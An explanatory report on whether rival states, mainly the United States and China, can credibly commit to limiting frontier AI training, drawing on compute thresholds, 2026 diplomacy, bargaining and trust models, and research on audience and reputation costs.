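# Whether rival states can believe a government's promise to limit frontier AI training

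## What a promise to limit AI training is, and where governments stand

A training limit is a government rule or pledge that caps, slows or halts the training of the most capable AI models, usually by setting a ceiling on the computation used. Supporters expect very powerful AI to bring serious dangers, such as engineered pandemics or systems that humans can no longer control, and they want time to prepare. Some supporters build the models themselves. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" AI development.

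If one government limits its developers' AI training and a rival does not, the first may fall behind in a technology that both regard as a source of economic and military strength. So before giving anything up, each has to judge whether the other's promise will last. The United States and China are the main pair of rivals, because their companies train most of the strongest models. A US pledge may have to pass a divided Congress, while the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party can adopt or drop a policy without asking anyone else. It isn't obvious which kind of promise a rival should trust more. No state has yet promised to limit frontier AI training, so most of the historical evidence comes from arms control.

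### Why computation is the usual thing to cap

A model consists of a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, computers feed the model text in small pieces, compare its prediction of the next piece with the real one, and adjust the parameters to make that prediction slightly better. They repeat this for trillions of pieces. The first stage, pre-training, gives the model its basic abilities and takes the most time and money. "Frontier" training means training at or near the scale of the strongest models of the day, so the amount of computation it involves grows from year to year.

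Developers measure that work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. For a standard language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of pieces of text

Making the guess takes two of the six operations (a multiplication and an addition for each parameter), and working out the correction takes about four. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion pieces of text therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second would need about 3,800 years to do this, while 50,000 such chips would need four weeks.

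That arithmetic explains most of the appeal of a computing cap. The developer can work out the figure before the run begins, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. Fifty thousand chips also need a supplier, a building and a lot of electricity, all of which are hard to hide and slow to arrange. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites 12 months as the fastest planned build time for a gigawatt-scale data centre, and around four months as the fastest completed build of any frontier facility. The United States and the European Union have both set computation thresholds that trigger lighter duties but do not forbid runs of any size. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training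 has used more than 10^25 operations.

A ceiling on computation slows AI progress but does not stop it, because computation only partly determines what a model can do. Finke points out that better data and better algorithms would go on improving models even if governments set the ceiling below the level that companies commonly use. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every year. After three years under a fixed ceiling, a developer could build a model that would have taken eight times the ceiling at the start.

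A pause is stronger because, for some period, nobody under the rule trains models above a given level. The difference between a pause and a ceiling can be small, depending on how low the ceiling is and how it later changes. Finke imagines governments raising the ceiling in steps, each following a "relaxation condition" agreed beforehand, such as the end of a fixed period or a finding by experts that the risks have fallen. A large enough increase amounts to ending the agreement. Lifland and colleagues use a broader idea, "pacing the frontier", which means moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. This is closer to what people are worried about, but a rival would find it much harder to check than a count of operations, since the two sides would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

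Promises about how AI will be used are separate from promises to limit training. According to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, President Trump and President Xi agreed at Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Both countries could honour it and still train models ten times larger the following year.

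### The legal forms a pledge can take

The weakest form of promise is a leader's statement in a speech, a post, or a press conference. It creates no legal duty, and another statement can cancel it, but it may still matter politically.

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It has legal force only within powers that the Constitution or an existing law already gives the president, so an order forbidding a private company to train a model would need a statute authorizing it and would probably be challenged in court. A later president can revoke an executive order by signing another one. Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting rule, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

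An executive agreement is a commitment the president makes with one or more foreign governments without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. The president sometimes acts alone and sometimes with the backing of ordinary majorities in Congress. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Such an agreement can bind the country under international law, though there may be very little at home to keep the country from abandoning it.

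A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs. A statute limiting AI training could create offences, fund inspectors and give a regulator power over companies, and Congress would have to pass another law to repeal it.

The ratified treaty is at the top of the usual ranking. Two-thirds of the senators present must approve it before the president can ratify it, which makes it binding on the country. However, treaties and statutes have equal standing in US law, and where they conflict the later one generally prevails. A treaty adds an obligation to other states, but it often needs a statute before anyone at home has to obey it. A treaty that caps training and a law that makes companies comply would be stronger together than either alone.

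China also has laws, regulations and ratified treaties, and the Standing Committee of its National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important agreements. But the party leadership settles the policy before the legislature votes. In China, a pledge's legal form therefore gives outsiders a weaker indication of how many people would have to agree to undo it.

### Four terms from political science

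A pledge can be legally binding without being believable, or the reverse. Political scientists call a pledge about future conduct a *credible commitment* when others have reason to believe the promiser will keep it when the time comes. A mortgage is an everyday example. The bank need not know whether the borrower is honest, because a borrower who stops paying loses the house. It is hard to find equivalent collateral for promises between great powers. Finke assumes that signatories to an AI agreement could not switch off each other's data centres, and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation might be enough, but it is a much weaker guarantee than collateral.

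A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. If a couple own a flat jointly, either can stop a sale by refusing to sign. The US president is a veto player for new laws. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

*Legislative fragmentation* is the division of lawmaking power among chambers and parties, so that several must agree before policy changes. Congress is fragmented even when one party wins both chambers, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote by prolonging debate. Wiblin counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats after the November 2026 elections. That leaves them four votes short of overcoming a filibuster and much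 further from overriding a veto by Trump.

*Executive control* is the power of one leader or ruling party to adopt or drop a policy without another body's consent. China's leadership has this power over far more of national policy than a US president does. But when Trump makes a promise by statement or executive order, rather than through the constitutional process for a law or treaty, a foreign government is also relying on one man's decision.

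### Where the two governments stood in December 2026

As far as public reporting shows, no government had announced a cap on frontier training by early December 2026, and the closest the two main rivals had come was an agreement to talk.

Beijing confirmed in May that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who run the trade talks, took charge of it. The two had already held a first session, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Trump and Xi then endorsed the arrangement at their Washington summit in late September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to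 establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the two countries will hold another exchange by November and set up a separate channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) agrees on all these points.

The United States and China disagree about what to call their AI dialogue. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to that term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that it respected the American wording. Chinese statements continued to refer to artificial intelligence. The disagreement is small, but it shows that even a friendly summit left room for two accounts of the same understanding. The two governments have little of substance to dispute, since neither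 promised to refrain from anything.

The incident channel was also still mostly undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would trigger it or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, Bessent and He had discussed notification of incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold. A training limit would need a similar reporting system on a larger scale, because a government cannot vouch for computing runs it doesn't know about.

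Bessent described the arrangement in more detail on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that he warned against "illusions" about their differences. ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, which is consistent with the official texts from September.

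In mid-September, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. After the summit he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and intended to keep that lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Finke, drawing on published estimates, puts the gap at around seven months. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump went further, saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

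China's position is harder to interpret. On 14 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, about the American executives' calls for a slowdown. He answered that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, and he urged open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Mint adds that the reporter also mentioned fears of China gaining the advantage in AI, so Guo may have been objecting to that idea as much as to slowing down. Guo offered no limit, but he did not rule one out as Trump did. Two weeks later Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance and that China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). In Shenzhen, while Trump was rejecting global rules,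 Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, though the brief account in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contains no proposal to restrict training.

The pressure for binding limits has come mostly from outside the US and Chinese governments. On 30 November Amodei set out principles for US federal legislation, and OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model, though a company's delay does not commit any government. Amodei has conceded that the United States and China may be unable to agree on a limit that each could verify the other was keeping, according to Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026).

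Li, director of the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing, describes the same obstacle from China's side in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*. Li goes further than Guo and raises the possibility of the two countries jointly controlling the pace of development. But Li also calls the present situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on even though both might prefer to slow down together. Li writes that everyone moves faster as the calls to slow down grow louder, and that neither side is willing to pause alone.

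## Why a rival doubts a promise to hold back

In the prisoner's dilemma that Li describes, Washington and Beijing could fail to agree on a limit on AI training even if both wanted one and understood each other's intentions perfectly, because each can see that the other would later gain by breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they developed the theory of it mainly to explain wars.

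### How a bargain fails between governments that understand each other

Wars are puzzling if the people who start them are rational, because fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, gives a simple example. If one country has an 80% chance of beating another, the two could divide what is at stake roughly 80 to 20, and both would do better than they could expect to by fighting.

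*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why states may fail to reach a settlement they would both prefer to war. The first is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to lie about it, so a rival discounts what they say. The second is the commitment problem, which is that a government may have reason to break the agreement later. Full information would solve the first problem but not the second.

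Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, though, neither can convince the other that he will keep the peace. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often sustain a bargain because each can punish the other for cheating. That doesn't help the gunslingers, because the one who is shot dead can't retaliate.

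Fearon thinks that pure cases of this kind are rare between states. He does not find European leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first. He gives more weight to expected shifts in power. Suppose state A is weak today and will be strong in five years. A would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more from state B. But A will have no reason to keep that promise once it is strong, and B can foresee this, so B may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. B fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if A never attacked.

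Germany's leaders had this worry about Russia's growing army before the First World War. Russia might have wished to promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon says such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia would have adopted a bolder policy whatever its leaders had wanted in 1914, because Austria would have had to accept it. He claims only that this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

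Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift has to be. A bargain fails when one side's expected gain in power is bigger than what the two sides save by not fighting. For very patient states in his simplest model, the condition is:

Δ × (1 − c) > c

Here c is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy, and Δ is the expected rise in the rival's chance of winning. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points makes fighting now the better choice. If it would destroy half, no rise is large enough. By this reasoning, two nuclear powers should be very reluctant to fight over AI. But a government loses much less by abandoning a training limit than by starting a war, so it might abandon the limit in response to a much smaller expected rise.

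The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Powell describes an earlier model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that is a source of military strength. They never fight as long as each concession moves the balance of power only slightly. A sudden jump, such as the loss of a mountain pass that controls the border, can end the concessions and lead to war. If AI gave its leading developer a slowly growing advantage, the two governments could keep renegotiating, but a sudden leap would leave them no time to do so.

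More openness might not help. Powell points to Britain in the 1930s, which began the decade unsure how much Hitler wanted and became more willing to fight as it found out. Talks like those between Bessent and He may clear up misunderstandings, but they could also convince one side that the other intends to race.

Fearon does see one way out, because a rising state may have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength so that it is less threatening and less likely to be attacked. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. A training limit is similar in that the leader gives up some of its advantage. However, Fearon's remedy requires a reliable transfer of strength. A province that has changed hands is hard to take back, whereas a government that caps training keeps its chips, engineers and methods,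 and can start again by lifting the cap.

### What cheating has to pay

The gunslingers are an extreme case, because one betrayal ends the relationship. When both sides would survive a betrayal, the threat of retaliation may be enough to deter one, and arithmetic shows when it is.

Suppose the United States and China decide each year whether to keep a limit. If both keep it, each gets a reward R of 3. If both race, each gets a punishment payoff P of 1. If only one races, it gets a temptation payoff T, initially 5, and the other gets 0. Each government holds back as long as the other does, and races forever after the first violation. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much next year's payoff counts compared with this year's.

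Keeping the limit brings R every year, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. Cheating brings T once and P in every later year, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Restraint pays at least as well when:

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

When T is 5, d must be at least 0.5, so a government will keep the bargain if it values next year at least half as much as this year. When T is 50, d must be at least about 0.96. If cheating goes undetected for several years (k), the cheater collects T in each of them before the retaliation starts. The condition then applies to d^k instead of d, so d must be even higher.

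| Yearly payoff from cheating (T) | Years of cheating before the rival responds (k) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.99 |

Impatience lowers d, but so does an expectation among leaders that the arrangement will collapse anyway, for example because of an election or a crisis over Taiwan. If they put the chance of that at 30% a year, d cannot be higher than 0.7, which is high enough for only the first row of the table.

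In each of these rows, a sufficiently patient government would keep its word, unless cheating brings a permanent decisive advantage worth more than R every year. The cheater then does better in the first year and in every year after it, so no value of d is high enough to prevent cheating. Patience makes cheating more attractive in this case, because a patient government cares more about a gain that lasts.

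A government that cheated could not be sure of gaining such an advantage. Suppose cheating has some chance of bringing a permanent gain worth 21 a year, and otherwise leads to the ordinary race worth 1. Even an extremely patient government would cheat if it put that chance above 10%. If the gain were worth 201 a year, the threshold would fall to 1%. So a rival can reasonably doubt a pledge even if AI dominance is unlikely, provided the gain is large enough and the rival thinks the other government believes it is that large.

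### How much trust is enough

A government that worries about losing control of AI systems might prefer a joint limit even to racing alone, and would break the limit only out of fear that the other side was about to. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. It may describe rival governments better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather cheat than cooperate.

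Political scientist Andrew Kydd based his theory of trust on the problem that neither state knows whether its rival is benign or hostile. In his model, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe it in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, a benign state prefers to return cooperation, while a hostile one prefers to exploit it. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to its rival being benign.

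How much trust a state needs before it holds back depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose a benign government gets 4 from mutual restraint, 3 from racing alone, 2 from mutual racing and 0 from holding back alone, and let p be the probability it assigns to its rival holding back. If it holds back, it can expect 4p. If it races, it can expect 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good when p is 2/3 or more. If holding back alone instead gives it −6, p must be at least 8/9, or about 0.89. The government prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome in both cases, but if it is 80% confident that its rival will hold back, it does better by holding back only in the first.

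Kydd proposes that states with little trust in each other start with a smaller step. In his model the two states meet twice, and the first meeting matters less than the second. The first step should be important enough that a hostile state would rather exploit it than wait, but not so important that a benign state is afraid to take it. A state that cooperates on such a step shows that it is benign. Yoder and Haynes give a benign state payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for defecting alone, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. A hostile state gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 2 for defecting alone. With these payoffs and trust of 25%, the stakes of the first step must be between 50% and 100% of the stakes of the second. With trust of 10%, they must be between 20% and 25%. In theory a suitable step always exists, but the less the two states trust each other, the more precisely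 they have to choose it.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. Medium-sized first steps worked best, as Kydd predicts. But the players cooperated much less often than the model implies, and they remained quite uncertain about each other even after the most convincing signals. Low initial trust also did more damage than the model predicts. Unlike laboratory subjects, governments have intelligence services and years to study a rival, but they also have far more to lose.

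For AI, the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September is probably too small a step to be useful. A government that meant to race would have agreed to it too, since it would give up almost nothing by doing so. A full halt would be too large a step for anyone who thinks that falling behind could be fatal. Each side would learn more from an intermediate step, such as a short joint delay of the largest training runs. Even then, the model depends on a benign state staying benign between the first step and the second, which an election can change.

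### Whether AI can give a decisive advantage

Both games have very different outcomes if a lead in AI could give one state a permanent decisive advantage over its rival. A decisive advantage is a lead in power so large that rivals can no longer resist or punish the state that holds it. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires that the state can keep this position indefinitely. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that, to give a state this advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would have to undermine the rival's ability to threaten retaliation.

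Some people think an advantage in AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects the advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a "transparent ocean" in which AI finds the submarines a country relies on to strike back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports similar worries about mobile missile launchers and a missile defence that lets nothing through. The worry is greatest if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because a small lead could then become a very large one before the other side can respond.

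Fearon makes one of the most thorough sceptical cases in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that even AI far beyond human ability is unlikely to end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. A disarming strike needs an enormous number of things to go right at once, and nobody can test it beforehand. The target can make it harder at little expense by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, using decoys, or choosing its moves by something like a coin toss, which no amount of intelligence can predict without the relevant physical information. If missile defences became very good, the target could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country, perhaps by the routes that drug traffickers use. Even a brilliant weapon design has to pass through factories and military organisations,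 where thousands of small decisions slow it down.

Fearon concludes that being first to very advanced AI would not bring the kind of sudden military gain that would justify a panicked race. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he says nuclear strategy might then be a fairly minor concern. His countermeasures also take time, and he accepts that rushing to restore deterrence would bring its own dangers.

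His case against a disarming strike seems strong, at least for a country that sees the threat coming. If he is right, a cheated government could still retaliate, and the table above applies rather than the gunslingers' problem. That makes a training limit easier to believe in, but not safe. In Fearon's 1995 article, a shift in power causes trouble well before it threatens anyone's survival. He says the United States fought the 1991 war over Kuwait to stop Iraq from gaining leverage over oil, although Iraq was not going to invade America. A country with a large lead in AI might likewise get its way on trade or Taiwan while its rival's nuclear weapons remained usable. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls something close to this "subnuclear dominance".

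Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. In another chapter, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. The record on preventive attacks is more reassuring. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. But secretly breaking a training limit is a far less frightening step, so this record doesn't show that a worried government would keep its pledge.

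Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, sees the greatest danger in a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to very powerful AI. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. A training limit would lengthen the period of uncertainty. It might still reduce the danger if it came with good information about what each side was doing, but a promise alone would leave both governments uncertain for longer.

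### How the American lead changes the calculation

In the worked games the two players are identical, but in reality the United States is ahead of China. Trump puts the lead at a year or more, and Finke puts it at about seven months. How much the lead matters depends on the kind of limit.

A fixed ceiling at today's American level would end the United States' lead even if nobody cheated, because Chinese developers could catch up to it. That might take around seven months at the current pace, based on Finke's figure. A rule that slowed both countries by the same proportion would preserve the gap, so Beijing has good reason to refuse it. The two governments may therefore disagree about which limit is fair before either considers whether the other would keep to it.

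Because the United States is ahead, China also has more to lose from being the only one to hold back. China would roughly draw level if it secretly trained at full speed for seven months while the United States stood still, whereas the United States would double its lead to fourteen months by doing the same. In the trust game, China is therefore closer to the player who needs 89% confidence than to the one who needs 67%. By Trump's figure, American negotiators can be more relaxed, since China would have to cheat undetected for a year or more just to catch up.

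These comparisons assume that a month of lead keeps the same value. If AI starts to do most of the research on its successors, a seven-month lead could matter much more than it does now. Fearon's 2025 chapter suggests a reason to expect a lead to matter less militarily, since turning a better model into working weapons requires production and organisation. A lead of a few months might be gone before the leader had finished building anything with it. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that slow diffusion through the economy, as in the Industrial Revolution, would let other states keep rough military parity.

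### Whether fear of accidents changes the game

A race might also hurt the country that wins it. Brundage argues that competition is already pushing companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will become more serious as AI improves. If both governments took this risk seriously enough, they would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

The earlier payoffs were 3 for joint restraint, 5 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. If racing by one or both countries carried a 10% chance of a disaster that would reduce each country's payoff by 30, the expected loss would be 3. Racing alone would then be worth 2, less than joint restraint, while mutual racing would be worth −2 and holding back alone −3. Each side would keep a limit if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to do so.

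That calculation assumes the risk is the same whether one country races or two. If the second racer adds another 10%, the payoff from mutual racing falls to −5, and each government does better by holding back, whatever the other does. A government's choice therefore depends heavily on whether stopping its own training makes it safer when its rival carries on. It may reason that its restraint achieves very little if one reckless developer anywhere is enough to cause the disaster, but it has a reason to slow down alone if the danger comes mostly from its own systems.

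Fearon thought in 1995 that two states in a pure stag hunt should have little trouble cooperating, because they could simply talk. That holds only if each knows that the other sees the game the same way. A pledge is more believable when the people who would have to keep it visibly fear accidents. The AI company employees who signed the open letter on pacing do not control either government. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and Guo has complained of fear-mongering. Either government may be more worried in private, but its rival would take a considerable risk by relying on that.

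## What it costs a leader to break a public promise

A rival may be able to see what a government's leader would lose by breaking a promise, even if it can't see what that government privately fears. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces this idea to Thomas Schelling, an economist who used game theory in the 1950s. The problem then was how the United States could convincingly threaten war to defend interests all over the world. Schelling argued that a state should tie its own hands so that it could not easily back out.

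Most of the research since then has been about threats to use force. A training limit is a promise to hold back, and there are far fewer studies of whether leaders face consequences for breaking such promises.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a public confrontation between two governments, each deciding from moment to moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an *audience cost*, the political damage from not doing what he said he would do. This damage grows the longer the confrontation lasts. A leader who doesn't intend to fight therefore has a reason to back down early, so one who holds out gives the other side some evidence that he will fight.

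In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon later distinguished two ways a leader can show that he means what he says. He can tie his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he breaks his word, such as making a commitment in front of voters. Or he can sink costs by spending something up front that he can't recover. A sunk cost doesn't change his later choice, so it is useful only as evidence that he cares about the issue, since a leader who didn't care would be less likely to pay it.

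Mobilising troops is the usual example of a sunk cost, but not a pure one, because it also makes the army more likely to win. Fearon thought pure examples were rare.

### Four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) points out that Fearon's distinction rests on two separate questions. One is whether the state incurs the cost now or later, and the other is whether the amount depends on what the state does next. Combining the answers gives four kinds of cost, two of which Fearon had not named. *Installment costs* fall due in the future whatever the state does. If the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. The state incurs *reducible costs* now but can recover some or all of them by keeping its word. A government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters recovers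 part of their cost if it does fight, because the shelters reduce the damage at home.

All four could apply to a training limit:

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Compensating AI companies for training runs they have cancelled |
| Installment | Later | None | Funding a permanent inspectorate every year |
| Reducible | Now | The government recovers some or all of the cost | Depositing AI chips in a third country, which may seize them if the government breaks the limit |
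| Tying hands | Later | The government pays nothing | A president telling voters to judge him on whether he keeps the limit |

The state may stop paying for the inspectorate, a weakness Quek notes in many installment costs. Congress could cut the inspectors' budget a year later, so a rival would have to believe a promise to keep funding them before it could believe the promise to limit training.

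Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a piece of territory, and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
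|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |

A small sunk, installment or tied-hands cost made the threat no more believable than no cost. The slight dips in the middle column could be chance. Large sunk and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable, but the gain from a large installment cost over none was too small to rule out chance. Reducible costs increased believability at both levels and had the biggest effect, at 1.84 points. The ratings at zero cost differ a lot between rows, probably because the wording also differed, so it is safer to compare ratings within a row than between rows.

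The participants were ordinary Americans judging a threat between two unnamed countries, so the results are only a rough guide to how Beijing would interpret an American promise, or Washington a Chinese one. They suggest that a government gains little from modest gestures, and that a deposit it can lose deserves more attention than it usually gets.

### What voters do in experiments

A public promise binds a leader only if people at home are willing to punish him for breaking it. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that they would. His surveys described a president who makes a threat and then backs down. Respondents disapproved under a wide range of conditions, and more strongly as escalation increased. It is less clear that a president can choose how much disapproval to risk. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political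 Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, interpret these results as showing that disapproval was stronger once fighting had begun, but that displays of force beforehand did not increase it. If promises work the same way, a president could not make a training limit much more binding by announcing it more dramatically.

People might disapprove of an empty threat because the leader broke his word or because they dislike the resulting policy. In Tomz's survey, 72% attributed their disapproval to the president saying one thing and doing another. The figure falls to 61% without those who thought he had simply misread the situation. But people may not know their own reasons, and some may have objected to the threat itself. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) accepts the criticism that comparing a leader who bluffs with one who stays out mixes several kinds of disapproval,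 including dislike of inconsistency, dislike of belligerence and doubts about competence.

*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) bears more directly on a training limit, because it also tested a broken promise not to act. The researchers told about 2,200 people, split into six groups, that one foreign country had invaded another. In some groups the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. In others he said that the United States would stay out and then sent troops. He lost support either way, but less for breaking the promise to stay out.

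Some of the groups also heard that new information had changed the president's mind. This explanation softened the reaction when he had broken a promise to stay out. It helped even more when he had dropped a threat, so much that respondents rewarded him for changing course. A president who wanted to leave an AI agreement would very likely claim new information too, perhaps intelligence that China was cheating, and few voters could check the claim.

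Later work on promises to stay out of a conflict is inconsistent. Takei (2025) reports in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* that Quek ran a similar experiment in 2017 and also found that people punished a leader for breaking a commitment to peace. But when Takei and Phil Paolino repeated the study by Levy and colleagues in 2023, they found no penalty for going in after promising to stay out. Takei suggests that the penalty may depend on the time and the context. A rival government would be unwise to rely on it for security when some surveys find it and others don't.

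The experiment by Levy and colleagues is also an imperfect match for a promise to limit AI training. They note that the promise they tested was aimed at the American public at least as much as at any foreign country. Breaking it also meant sending Americans to war, whereas a government that resumes AI training asks for no comparable sacrifice and may promise its voters an economic gain.

### The cost to a country's reputation abroad

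Foreigners may punish a broken promise even if voters don't. In May 2024, Takei's own experiment asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of each group also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Within each group, people judged the same behaviour and differed only in whether they knew about the promise, so the experiment tests the effect of inconsistency more cleanly than most of the work on threats.

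Respondents then rated how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4. For China, hearing about the broken promise lowered the average rating by 0.40 points and the share likely to believe future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell from 3.07 to 2.91 and the share fell by 5 percentage points, though the drop in the share could be due to chance. Takei had predicted a smaller effect for Japan because people tend to excuse an ally's behaviour and see a rival's as part of its character.

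Breaking the promise did little damage beyond reducing belief in future promises. Takei also asked whether respondents supported the change of policy, were willing to work with the government, and trusted that government or its citizens. Across Japan and China, only three of these eight comparisons showed a statistically significant loss, and willingness to work with the government did not fall significantly for either country. China did no worse than Japan on any of these measures.

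If opinion on AI followed the same pattern, a state that broke a training limit would find it harder to get its next promise believed but would keep most of its other relationships. A violation would damage China's reputation among Americans more than it would Japan's, and American allies might likewise forgive the United States fairly easily. The experiment had no Chinese participants, so it can't show how much an American violation would damage China's trust in the United States. Takei measured how people react after a promise has been broken, so his results also don't establish whether the reputational damage makes the original promise any more believable.

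### The record of past crises

Scholars who have looked for audience costs in history have found very few. In a 2012 work, Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and, Quek reports, found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

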